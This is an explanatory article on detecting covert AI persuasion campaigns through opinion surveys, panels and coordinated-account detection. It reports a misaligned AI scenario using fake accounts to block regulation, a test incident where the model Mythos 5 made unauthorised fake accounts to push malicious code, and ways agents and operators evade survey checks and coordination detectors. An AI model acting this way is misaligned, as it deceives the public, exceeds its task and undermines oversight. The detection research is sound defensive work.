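# Detecting covert AI persuasion campaigns from coordinated shifts in public opinion

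## What would a covert AI persuasion campaign look like, and what traces would it leave?

In a covert AI persuasion campaign, AI systems write or deliver messages as part of a sustained effort to change many people's views, and the audience does not know who is behind them. The messages might come from fake social media accounts, invented journalists, or a chatbot with an undisclosed agenda. Governments and private firms ran covert campaigns long before language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could write fluent text, but they had to pay people to write the posts. A language model can write posts cheaply and reply to strangers who argue with them.

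Several existing methods might reveal such a campaign. Pollsters measure what a population believes. Some social media researchers look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, and others track how a storyline spreads. But public opinion also changes constantly for other reasons, such as rising prices, wars and political scandals. A change whose main cause is not a hidden coordinated campaign is an organic shift, and a method that cannot distinguish organic shifts from those caused mainly by such a campaign is of limited use.

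### Persuasion as a route to power

Worries about covert campaigns mostly involve governments, political parties and companies. Some AI safety researchers also worry that an AI system with goals of its own might run one.

A misaligned AI system has goals that differ from those its developers intended. As *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) sets out, power and resources help with almost any goal, so researchers expect a capable misaligned system to seek them. It would need people for much of this, because people own the data centres, pass the laws and decide whether to switch the system off. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects strong claims that words alone could be enough, including the view that an AI which perfectly understood human thinking would gain vast power just by sending emails or writing tweets. It also quotes a forecast by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,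 that AI will be capable of superhuman persuasion "well before it is superhuman at general intelligence".

A realistic campaign would probably be dull. Imagine a widely used AI system that acts to avoid restrictions. For two years it runs thousands of accounts arguing that safety audits are a racket and that the regulator is corrupt. No single post is remarkable. Support for an audit law falls from 60 to 48 percent, the legislature drops the bill, and a later attempt to restrict the system fails for lack of votes.

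Daniel Kokotajlo argued for taking such mild versions seriously in *Persuasion Tools*, a 2020 Center on Long-Term Risk essay labelled "speculation". It lists tools that mostly existed already in weak form, including software that tests which message works on which audience, recommendation feeds, and chatbots. Kokotajlo expected these to improve gradually and defences to improve too. He thought an analysis tool that made a group's ideas spread just 10 percent better would already be a big deal. His way of dating an AI takeover matters most for detection. He counts it from the moment when people can no longer reduce the risk, which could come well before any AI visibly holds power. If persuasion makes a society worse at noticing and solving problems, that moment comes sooner.

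A useful warning would have to come before then. Opinion polls could provide one if an AI sought power through mass persuasion, because it would have to change many minds first and pollsters already question the public at regular intervals. But an AI that needed the cooperation of only forty engineers and one minister could persuade them without shifting any national poll, and a more persuasive AI would need fewer people.

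It is also unclear how well mass persuasion works. People have long dealt with strangers who want something from them, which is some reason to expect that short messages from untrusted sources rarely change important decisions. But friends and partners probably influence each other a great deal, and the main limit on that kind of influence is time, which AI systems have. *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, by the researcher Renée DiResta (2026), treats how much foreign campaigns that already use AI affect public opinion as an open question.

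No publicly documented mass persuasion campaign is known to have begun on an AI's own initiative. People chose the goal in the documented campaigns, including the most automated ones. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, 2026) describes AI agents (systems that operate software and complete tasks on their own) handling every stage of a campaign, but the agents were working for states and private groups.

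The nearest thing to an exception is a small incident in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure one software maintainer into accepting malicious code. AISI (2026) reported that nobody had authorised this, although the model was working on a task the testers had set. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated. They also found that it frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people, so its belief in a simulation is a weak excuse.

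### AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), a policy article in *Science*, describes in detail what a more advanced campaign could look like. It contrasts this with older operations, which platforms police as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts work together under false identities to mislead people about who is speaking. These operations relied on repetition, rigid scripts and manual scheduling. In the 2016 Twitter operation of Russia's Internet Research Agency, only 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues do not attribute this to technical limits alone. They note that the agency also wanted to sow uncertainty and distrust, which a measure of opinions or turnout could easily miss.

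An AI swarm is a large set of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities that pursue one goal while varying what they say. The article gives swarms five defining capabilities:

- The agents keep persistent identities and memories. An account could spend a year in an online community, become a familiar name there, and shift the conversation slowly.
- They coordinate toward shared objectives while varying tone and content. Each agent could adapt to its surroundings and synchronise with a central node only now and then, which leaves investigators no common script to find.
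- They adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and human replies. A swarm might test huge numbers of message variants and spread whichever one wins.
- They operate with minimal human oversight, so a single adversary could run thousands of personas.
- They can deploy across platforms. A detector that one platform runs on its own data would then cover only part of the swarm.

Much of the campaign's persuasive force would come from making a view seem widely held, because people judge what is reasonable partly by what others around them seem to think. A swarm of AI accounts that posts the same opinion in a veterans' group and a student forum, in each group's own language, could make a fringe view look like agreement across political lines. Schroeder and colleagues call this synthetic consensus.

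Most of this is projection. The article says swarms "could" or "may" do these things, and that the harms to democracy depend on how platforms are designed and what they reward. It also documents narrower cases, none of which combines the five capabilities. In earlier studies, people rated falsehoods from language models as more human-like than those written by humans, and language models shifted deep-seated beliefs in laboratory settings. Deepfakes, which are fabricated recordings or images of real people, appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network known as "Pravda" has copied articles across hundreds of web domains that few humans visit, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them as training data.

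USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes agents that, once a person had set the goal, wrote their own posts, learned what worked and copied their teammates' successes. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the study took place entirely in simulation, with small groups of agents on an imitation of X. The real campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues described involved hundreds of agents but were crude.

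*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, an analysis of Russian and Chinese fake accounts by the company Two Six Technologies, reports contrary evidence. Posting by these accounts halved during 2024–2026, and the number active on X stayed between 5,000 and 11,000 for each country. The operators were probably using AI to write better posts, and were not widely using agents to create new accounts. This is decent evidence about typical state operators but weaker evidence about swarms, because the count includes only accounts that the company recognised as fake. Nobody appears to have publicly documented a swarm with all five capabilities, but we would expect that whether no such swarm existed or one worked well enough to avoid detection.

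### Four stages and their traces

Social media campaigns follow roughly the same steps whoever runs them. People or AI systems produce the messages and then distribute them. Some people who see the messages repeat them, and some change their minds.

| Stage | Trace | Tool | Who can look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Requests and answers in an AI company's logs; batches of new accounts | Misuse monitoring; sign-up checks | The AI company or the platform |
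| Distribution | Posts, their timing, and links between accounts | Coordination detectors | Platforms, and researchers with access to their data |
| Uptake | Ordinary people repeating a claim or searching for it | Narrative tracking; search statistics | Platforms, researchers, journalists |
| Effect | Changed attitudes | Opinion surveys | Anyone who can pay for a survey |

Producing propaganda can leave the most direct evidence, because an operator who asks a model to write it may state the purpose in the request. For example, the Hebrew-language article *OpenAI Revealed* (Adelson, 2026) reported that OpenAI had exposed operators in Iran who used ChatGPT to place almost 100 articles on well-known news sites under the names of invented journalists. According to DiResta, Iranian state propagandists also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns.

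All of this depends on the operator using a model that a company hosts. With an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, the only logs are on the operator's own machines. The groups that Frenkel and colleagues described used freely downloadable Chinese models and had turned off the safeguards in most cases. If the operator is a misaligned AI running on its developer's servers, the developer can record everything it writes, which is far better access than anyone has to a foreign propaganda office. The developer would lose that access if the AI obtained computing power elsewhere.

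Distribution is harder to hide, because posts have to reach the public to have any effect. Coordination detectors flag accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be independent, such as forty accounts that repeatedly share the same links within the same minute. Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to make this similarity less obvious by using realistic profile pictures, fitting slang and irregular posting hours. A campaign that worked through private chatbot conversations would not leave this trace.

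The next stage is exposure, which is contact between a person and a campaign's messages. Platforms can log what they showed to whom, but outsiders mostly have to guess. Outsiders can find traces again at uptake, when people with no part in the campaign start repeating its narrative, a claim or storyline that recurs across many messages in different words. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes how researchers at Clemson University tracked fabricated stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, from a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 through social media and into Google searches. Someone who searches for a rumour has very likely encountered it and cared enough to look it up, but may not believe it. According to the article, Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and aim instead to influence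 what they talk about. Uptake can therefore be large while the effect on attitudes is close to zero.

The effect on opinion appears last, partly because messages have to exist and reach people before they can persuade anyone. The effect can also be too small for polls to detect at first. Suppose a campaign reaches one adult in ten and changes the minds of one in twenty of those. National opinion has then moved by half a percentage point, well within the margin of error of about three points for an ordinary poll of a thousand people, even though the fake accounts have been there since the first day. Pollsters also repeat any given question only occasionally, and there are many questions they never ask.

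Surveys are the only tool in the table that measures shifts in public opinion, which are what people worry about. But a fall in support for a law looks the same in survey data whether an AI swarm or a week of bad news caused it. Logs and account networks can establish that a campaign exists without showing whether it influenced anyone, as in the case of the Russian operation of 2016.

### The vocabulary of detection

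A kitchen smoke alarm can illustrate the statistical terms needed to judge these tools. Suppose that a household cooks on 1,000 evenings and a real fire breaks out on two of them. The base rate, the share of all cases that are real, is 0.2 percent. Suppose the alarm sounds on both of those evenings and also, because of burnt toast, on 50 of the 998 harmless ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, is about 5 percent. The household hears 52 alarms, and only two of them mean fire, so the alarm's precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is just under 4 percent. Precision is this low even though the alarm works properly, because fires are so rare that a small false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

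Measuring a detector's accuracy requires ground truth, meaning certain knowledge of which accounts or messages belong to a campaign. Investigators come close to it when a company opens its records or an insider talks, but every list of known campaigns omits the undetected ones. Nobody knows how common real campaigns are either, so a detector's precision in everyday use is hard to state.

Lead time is the interval between an alarm and the harm it warns of. In a kitchen fire, it is the few minutes before the fire blocks the door, and an alarm that sounds after that is accurate but too late to help. In the scenario Kokotajlo described, the warning has to come while people can still reduce the risk, and they could lose that ability without anyone noticing.

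## What can opinion surveys see?

Suppose a pollster had tracked support for the hypothetical audit law described earlier as it fell from 60 to 48 percent over two years. The pollster could have asked a new sample the same questions each time, which is called a repeated cross-section, or questioned the same people repeatedly in a panel survey.

Fresh samples of 1,000 people would contain about 600 supporters at the start and 480 at the end. That is a net fall of 12 points, but it could have happened in many ways. Perhaps 120 people in every 1,000 turned against the law and nobody moved the other way, or 300 turned against it and 180 came to support it. Older supporters dying and younger opponents turning 18 could also account for a small part of the fall without anyone changing their mind.

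A pollster can separate these cases with a panel, which provides at least two answers from each person. The pollster can also check whether the people who switched are mostly young, live in one region or use the same social network. A campaign aimed at particular groups would produce this kind of pattern, but so would many ordinary events.

### Three panels and their speed

Pew Research Center recruits members of its American Trends Panel by posting letters to randomly chosen home addresses across the United States (*The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, 2026). In May 2026 it invited all 11,190 active members to take one survey, and 10,091 did. Other surveys go to only part of the panel. Pew ran the panel's 189th survey in March 2026 and its 198th in August, an average of one every two and a half weeks.

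Interviewing usually takes a week or two, and the wait for results varies. Pew Research Center finished one round of interviews on 30 August 2026 and dated the report 3 September. It finished another round on 1 June but did not release the report until 1 September.

The Dutch LISS panel works at a similar pace. According to Centerdata's *LISS panel*, it has about 7,500 people in 5,000 households, chosen at random from the national population register, who fill in several questionnaires a month. Outside researchers can pay to add questions and typically get the data within a month of fieldwork ending. The panel also repeats eight core questionnaires every year.

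Understanding Society, a British study that began in 2009, is much slower. It interviews each member once a year and spreads each round over two calendar years. ISER's *Wave 15 of Understanding Society* (2025) announced the release of the 2023–24 interviews in December 2025. Questions on immigration and political engagement appear only in some rounds. The study can move faster, as it did when it ran short monthly web surveys at the start of the Covid pandemic (Understanding Society, 2026). But its normal schedule makes it more useful for studying a past campaign than for stopping a current one.

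A well-funded researcher can get a new question answered within weeks, but finding a change in opinion takes two surveys. If nobody had asked about safety audits before the campaign started, the first survey would measure opinion that the campaign had already influenced. Asking people what they used to think is a poor substitute, because they often misremember. Someone would have to guess which opinions a campaign might target and ask about them before it started.

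### Errors that a larger sample does not cure

Sampling error comes from the luck of who ends up in the sample. A random sample of 800 people has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, meaning that about 95 in 100 such samples would give a result within 3.5 points of the truth. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people. A random sample of 10,091 would have a margin of 1.0 points. Pew states 1.4 for its sample of that size because it gives more weight to people from underrepresented groups, which makes the estimate somewhat less precise.

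Other errors, such as those from non-response, do not shrink when the pollster interviews more people. About 12 percent of the people Pew approaches answer its recruitment survey, 74 percent of those it then invites agree to join, 40 percent of those who joined are still active, and around 90 percent of active members answer a given survey. Multiplying these gives a response rate of 3 percent. Pew weights its respondents to match the adult population on characteristics such as age, education, party and 2024 vote, but weighting cannot correct for differences between people who answer and people with the same characteristics who do not.

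A constant difference of this kind does little to distort measurements of change, but a shift in people's willingness to answer can distort them. Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues noted in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (2018) that supporters of a losing candidate may be less likely to respond. The poll then shows a swing even though nobody has changed their mind. A campaign that embarrassed supporters of the audit law into silence could produce the same false swing.

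Question wording is another source of error. A pollster who asks about "safety audits" one year and "government audits" the next may record a change caused entirely by the wording. Polling firms also get consistently different results because they recruit and weight respondents differently. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017) calls these differences by their common name, house effects. If one firm usually finds three points more support for a law than its rivals, and it happens to publish most of the polls in June, the polling average will rise in June even if opinion hasn't changed.

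Panels avoid some of these problems but have one of their own, panel conditioning, in which being questioned can change how people answer. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, describe two broad forms. Repeated questions may push people to look up an issue and form a firmer view than they otherwise would have. People may also repeat their old answer to seem consistent after their view has changed, which would hide the change that a panel is meant to detect.

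Panels also lose members. The LISS panel's *Methodology* puts the loss at about 12 percent of respondents a year. In Understanding Society, people on lower incomes and people from ethnic minorities drop out more often, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Income Dynamics* (2026). Both panels have recruited extra members to compensate. Newcomers also help researchers detect conditioning, which is a likely explanation if they answer differently from similar long-standing members.

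The combined size of these errors is usually impossible to measure, because nobody knows what the whole population thinks. Elections are an exception, because their results show how people voted. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared the results of 608 US state-level races between 1998 and 2014 with 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of those races. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, roughly twice what most stated margins implied. Ranges that should have contained the result 95 percent of the time did so for 88 percent of presidential polls and only 73 percent of Senate polls. Polls of the same race also tended to be wrong in the same direction, by about two points on average, so averaging many of them would not have removed this shared error.

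Doubling every margin of error because of this would be a mistake. In the comments on the blog post *Survey Statistics* (2026), Andrew Gelman, one of the four researchers, agreed that the factor of two is not a general rule, since bias does not shrink as samples grow. Election pollsters also have to guess who will vote, and most opinion surveys do not. And the study measured errors in the level of support, not in changes over time. A firm that always overstates support for a law by two points will still measure a fall in support correctly. The stated margin is therefore best treated as a minimum, and the safest comparison is between surveys by the same firm, with the same wording and recruitment method.

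### How opinion normally moves

Even a survey without these errors would record many changes of opinion, most of them temporary. Kiley and Vaisey tested how often people change their minds for good, using 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US study. Between 2006 and 2014, the survey interviewed groups of adults, each group three times over four years.

The test compares how well the first two answers predict the third. If people have settled views and their answers only vary randomly around them, both earlier answers should predict the third equally well. If people change their minds, the second answer should predict it better, because it already reflects any change since the first.

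Interviewers asked 2,259 people three times whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion. In the second interview, 257 people changed their answer. If all of them had been wavering at random, about half, or 129, would have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The 18 extra people, under 1 percent of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change. A researcher with only the first two interviews might have reported that 11 percent of Americans had changed their minds.

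Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change for 40 percent of the questions. For most questions, fewer than 1 percent of people seemed to have made a lasting change, and the share never exceeded 5 percent. A later paper, *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, covers 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries and finds that personal change is common but generally small.

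Large shifts in opinion do happen organically, so a large, lasting shift within a few years is not necessarily suspicious. A lesser reason for caution is that Kiley and Vaisey's test cannot detect a shift that moves everyone in the same direction by the same amount, although the ordinary survey average would show it.

Same-sex marriage in the United States is the standard example of a large shift in public opinion. Gallup found 27 percent support for legal recognition in 1996, 53 percent in 2011, 60 percent in 2015 and 71 percent in 2023, an average rise of about 1.6 points a year. Activists campaigned hard for the change, but openly. All six of Kiley and Vaisey's questions about gay rights showed lasting change, which they link to the issue's prominence and to political leaders, including President Obama, publicly changing position. Support for legalising marijuana also rose considerably,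 but they found that most of that change came from new generations replacing older ones. Repeated cross-sections would show rising support in both cases, but a panel was needed to show how much of each rise came from people changing their minds.

Opinion can also move quickly in response to what governments do. In the thermostatic model, which the political scientist Christopher Wlezien set out in 1995, people compare current policy with the policy they want, much as a thermostat compares a room's temperature with its setting. When a government spends more on something, demand for still more spending falls, even if people's underlying preferences have not changed. Opinion on immigration seems to fit this model. Gallup found that 55 percent of Americans wanted less immigration in 2024 and only 30 percent did in 2025, after a new administration had tightened enforcement. This 25-point fall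 in one year was twice the fall in support for the imagined audit law.

Under the thermostatic model, support for regulating AI should fall somewhat after a government regulates it. An operator who opposed the rules would want to campaign covertly at the same time, so it would be hard to tell the campaign's effect from the expected decline.

### AI-generated respondents

Surveys also depend on the respondents being human. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested this assumption by building an AI agent that completes online questionnaires. One part reads the questions and enters the answers, imitating human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors. The other is a language model, usually OpenAI's o4-mini, instructed to answer as a person of a given age, education, income and home state. It keeps a record of its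 earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them.

Westwood ran the agent 300 times on each of 20 attention checks, the questions that survey firms use to catch bots and careless people. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8 percent. Some other tests try to expose AI systems with tasks that few humans could do, such as writing code in FORTRAN. The agent declined 97.7 percent of those tasks.

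A one-line instruction was enough to bias the agent's answers. The agent chose the Republicans' 2028 presidential candidate 97 percent of the time when told to favour the Republicans and 1 percent of the time when told to favour the Democrats, compared with 38 percent without either instruction. The mix of party affiliations it reported barely changed in either case. Pollsters often weight by party, but that would not remove the distortion if the fake Democrats and Republicans appeared in normal proportions.

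Westwood then took seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, with an average of 1,599 respondents, and calculated how many fake answers would have changed their results. Between 10 and 52 would have reversed which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. These numbers are small mainly because the race was close. If a candidate leads by 30 people in a sample of 1,600, 31 extra answers for the opponent reverse the lead.

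Distorting a survey result takes more fake answers when opinion is lopsided. To make 60 percent support for the audit law look like 48 percent, about 320 of 1,600 answers would have to be fake. Making support appear to fall by three points would take about 80 fake answers.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, doubt that an operator could get that many fake answers into a survey. They argue that passing one questionnaire is much easier than staying undetected for months in a managed panel, where firms such as Prolific and CloudResearch check devices, keep a history of each respondent and look for unusual patterns across many surveys. One of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their distinction is fair.

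Prolific has also built a detection tool and funded a study of how common AI respondents are. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the tool flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies. It flagged 16 percent of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outside researchers examine the tool.

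The best independent evidence comes from *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to learn how often humans fail them, then kept the five tests that worked best. Only 2.4 percent of these people failed at least one of the five, compared with 6 percent of respondents on Prolific, about 20 percent on a Qualtrics panel and 41 percent on Mechanical Turk. Some of those failures probably came from people who pasted in text or looked up answers. Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

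Zhang and colleagues also asked outside experts to build agents that could beat the tests. The tests caught all six agents whose designers had not seen the survey. They never caught the seventh, whose designer knew every test and could practise on them. That agent cost $6.23 per survey, while a human earned $1, so Zhang and colleagues consider it useless for making money. This is reassuring about ordinary fraud, but much less so about covert campaigns, which don't need to make a profit. At that price, 320 fake answers would cost about $2,000, plus the cost of obtaining the accounts. Survey firms can make evasion harder by changing their tests often and keeping them secret.

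Panels that choose their own members are much better protected. Westwood considers surveys that recruit from lists of addresses "likely" immune, and nobody can sign up for LISS or the American Trends Panel uninvited. A real member could still let a chatbot answer. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45 percent of Prolific participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. If many people relied on the same AI assistant, and that assistant promoted a particular view, it could influence survey results without any fake accounts. The risk is probably smaller for multiple-choice questions, because answering them takes less effort than asking a chatbot.

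Fake survey answers could help a covert campaign by creating the appearance of a shift in opinion or by hiding a real one. A fake shift could lead legislators to abandon a law the public still supports, or lead voters to think the law's opponents are the majority. If true support for the audit law had already fallen to 48 percent, about 370 fake supporters in a sample of 1,600 would hide the drop by keeping the published figure at 60. A pollster could look for either kind of deception by asking the same question in an open online survey and an address-based panel. The two results would normally differ by a few points because of house effects, but if the gap suddenly widened, the pollster would have reason to check who was answering.

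## How are coordinated accounts found?

Investigators look at social media accounts to find out whether anyone organised a fall in support for the audit law. What they can find depends largely on whether they work for the platform.

### What only the platform can see

Platform staff know each user's registered phone number, the devices and internet addresses they log in from, and who paid for any advertisements. If forty accounts supposedly belong to nurses in forty towns but log in from the same phone, staff can connect them regardless of what they post.

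Operators try to hide these signals. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network that registered accounts with phone numbers from the countries where its fake users supposedly lived. An Iranian network used clean devices and proxy servers, which hide a user's real internet address. Another Russian network invented a think tank in Israel and paid for its advertisements mostly in US dollars, euros and Guatemalan quetzales. Meta found this network using information from OpenAI.

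Some accounts leave no public trace, so outsiders who study posts can't detect them. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably to let them age before using them.

Meta removes covert influence networks under its policy on coordinated inauthentic behaviour, which covers accounts, pages and groups that work together "to mislead people using false identities". The policy applies even if everything a network posts is true, and it doesn't cover falsehoods that people post under their own names. The current wording seems narrower than a 2018 definition, which also covered groups that misled others about "what they are doing".

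Since it began reporting publicly in 2017, Meta has removed networks from 81 countries, including 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China. These networks targeted at least 135 countries, most often the United States, followed by Ukraine and France. The totals cover only the networks that Meta caught. Meta now reports removals less often than it used to. A list of past reports from Meta (2024) shows monthly reports in 2020 and 2021 and quarterly ones from 2022, while the August 2026 report covers roughly half a year.

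### Comparing accounts

Outsiders can see only public activity, and a well-made fake account can look normal on its own. Most detection methods therefore measure how similar accounts are to each other, according to *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026). *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general version of this approach.

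Researchers start with a guess about how an operator works. Someone who wants to promote a blog needs accounts to share its links, so a researcher could use shared links as the trace of coordination. Pacheco and colleagues tried retweets, images, sequences of hashtags, posting times, and usernames that passed from one account to another.

Suppose a researcher collects posts about the audit law from 1,000 accounts and records which links each account shared. Five of the accounts, A to E, shared these:

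| Link | Accounts sharing it, out of 1,000 | Weight | Which of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 500 | 1.1 | A, D, E |
| Newspaper editorial | 100 | 2.4 | B, D |
| Obscure blog post 1 | 4 | 5.5 | A, B, C |
| Obscure blog post 2 | 4 | 5.5 | A, B, C |
| Local club's newsletter | 4 | 5.5 | E |

The weighting scheme, known as TF-IDF, makes rare links count for more. Half of the accounts shared the news report, so it is unremarkable that A and E both did. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula in which a link's weight is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the link. The news report gets ln(1 + 1,000/500) = 1.1 and each blog post gets ln(1 + 1,000/4) = 5.5. If an account shares a link three times, the link's weight for that account triples.

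The researcher then calculates the cosine similarity of each pair of accounts. It runs from 0, for accounts with no links in common, to 1, for accounts that shared the same links in the same proportions. When nobody shares a link twice, the top of the fraction is the sum of the squared weights of the links both accounts shared. The bottom is the product of the two accounts' lengths, and an account's length is the square root of the sum of all its squared weights. For A and B:

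(5.5² + 5.5²) ÷ (√(1.1² + 5.5² + 5.5²) × √(2.4² + 5.5² + 5.5²)) = 60.5 ÷ (7.9 × 8.1) = 0.95

A and E have only the news report in common, so their similarity is 1.1² ÷ (7.9 × 5.6) = 0.03. If every link counted equally, it would be 0.41.

A and C score 0.99, and B and C score 0.96. None of the other seven pairs scores above 0.27. The researcher then discards the weaker pairs and looks for groups of accounts that remain connected. Any cutoff between 0.27 and 0.95 leaves A, B and C as a cluster and drops D and E. Pacheco and colleagues kept the most similar 0.5 or 1 percent of pairs in three of their five case studies. They recommend reading the posts in each cluster before drawing conclusions.

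### What chance would produce

A percentage cutoff always flags some pairs, even if every account is independent, and it can flag the wrong ones. Suppose a sixth account, F, shared only the news report and the editorial, as D did. D and F would score a perfect 1, higher than any pair in the suspicious cluster. Yet if accounts chose links independently, about 50 of the 1,000 would share both (1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1). Under the same assumption, the expected number sharing both blog posts is 0.016, but at least three accounts did.

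Pacheco and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding accounts with little activity, and left a formal test against chance to future work. Silva and colleagues have since built one. It simulates accounts that are as active as the real ones but choose links at random, with each link as popular as it is in the real data. For each combination of activity levels, the test compares 100,000 random pairs of simulated accounts and counts how many are at least as similar as the real pair. If 499 are, the p-value is (499 + 1) ÷ (100,000 + 1), or about 0.005.

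The correction matters a lot for active accounts. In data from a Cuban operation, Silva and colleagues compared two pairs of accounts, each with a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Random choice would produce that much similarity less than 1 percent of the time for the less active pair, and more than 90 percent of the time for the more active one.

A small p-value is weak evidence when many pairs are tested. A thousand accounts make 499,500 pairs, so about 5,000 of them would have p-values below 0.01 by chance. Silva and colleagues do not correct for this, and use the combined p-values only to rank accounts from most to least suspicious.

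### Timing

Sharing the same link is more suspicious when accounts repeatedly do it within seconds of each other. Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues, in *It Takes a Village to Manipulate the Media*, used this idea to study Facebook pages and groups before the Italian elections of 2018 and 2019. To set the time window, they took the 10 percent of links with the shortest gap between the first and second share, and used the median time these links took to collect half of their shares. They then kept only the pages and groups that repeatedly shared links within that window, more than four times in 2018 and more than three in 2019.

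This produced 24 networks in 2018 and 92 in 2019. In 2018, 39 percent of the coordinated shares led to sites that Italian debunking websites had blacklisted, compared with 5 percent of other shares. In 2019 the figures were nearly equal, at 4.9 and 4.5 percent. Giglietto and colleagues suggest that the networks had changed strategy or Facebook had enforced new policies. They also note that fixed blacklists go out of date because new outlets keep replacing old ones.

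Another approach compares only when accounts post, not what they post. Pacheco and colleagues divided time into half-hour intervals and looked for accounts that repeatedly posted in the same ones. They were searching for people who hype a cryptocurrency to sell it at a higher price. They found some, along with many coordinated spam accounts unrelated to cryptocurrency.

An operator can evade detection based on a fixed time window by adding delays between posts. *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) calls post timing "trivially easy to change" and instead looks for statistical regularities in how fast and how often pages share links.

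### How well the methods work

Researchers usually test these methods on accounts that a platform has already attributed to an operation, mixed with ordinary accounts that discussed the same topics. Silva and colleagues used nine such datasets. Only about half of the roughly 9,800 operation accounts had been active enough to analyse. In one Iranian operation, 227 of the 2,519 accounts had been active enough.

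The measure of success was the chance that a randomly chosen operation account ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The best method averaged about 0.75. It scored 1.0 on a Venezuelan operation and 0.97 on the Cuban one, but 0.34 on another Iranian operation, whose accounts looked less coordinated than ordinary users did. Someone facing an unknown campaign would not know in advance which of these cases it resembled.

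Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tested 26 operations and asked how large a coordinated group must be to be detectable. They give each pair of accounts a score of −ln(p) − 1, which averages zero for independent accounts. If k of n accounts are coordinated, fast algorithms can detect a small group only if the average score within it exceeds √n ÷ (k − 1). For larger groups, the threshold is √(2n(n − 1)) ÷ (k(k − 1)).

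With 50 coordinated accounts among 10,000, the threshold is 100 ÷ 49, or about 2.0, which corresponds to a typical p-value of 0.05 for pairs in the group. With 200 coordinated accounts, the threshold falls to 0.36, which corresponds to a typical p-value of 0.26. Pairs of independent accounts would typically have a p-value of 0.37, so the larger group is detectable even when each pair looks only slightly unusual. An operator could therefore make 200 accounts much harder to find by splitting them into four groups of 50 that never act together.

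Using several traces should help too, and in theory four independent, equally strong traces halve the threshold. The gain was smaller in the real data because most pairs of accounts had acted together in only one or two ways, and different traces involved different parts of each operation.

The results also depended on what Iannucci and colleagues counted as chance. Under one definition, which counts a burst of attention to a popular post as innocent, they expected easy detection in 36 percent of cases. Under a looser definition, which counts almost any shared timing as suspicious, they expected it in 84 percent. The looser definitions recovered the known operations better, but also made ordinary accounts look more coordinated.

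Finding a tight cluster doesn't prove much either. Under a definition that allows for each account's daily routine, the theory implied that the operation could not be detected in 51 cases. A search for dense clusters found a statistically significant one in 47 of them, but identified the operation's accounts better than chance in only 15.

All of these tests use operations that a platform caught as their ground truth. Iannucci and colleagues suspect that platforms mostly catch operations that make little effort to imitate ordinary timing, so the detection methods probably perform worse against more careful operators.

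### Coordinated does not mean fake

Many of the clusters these methods find are real people working together. On one day in October 2018, the largest hashtag cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found had 404 accounts, all using an app that posted calls for stricter gun laws on their behalf. Their study of the Syrian civil war found one cluster that supported the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue group, and another that opposed them.

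*Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook* (2025) applied the usual detection techniques and found some influence operations, but mostly other activity, such as media groups sharing their own stories, activists sharing memes, and networks advertising gambling or scams. *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans' narrative framing fan the spread*, a study of Covid-19 misinformation, found 1,390 Facebook pages, groups and profiles that shared links within 71 seconds of each other, but cautions that they may simply have been highly mobilised communities watching the same news.

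Coordinated accounts don't necessarily spread falsehoods. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) examined 191 posts that coordinated groups had amplified and judged 12 of them misleading.

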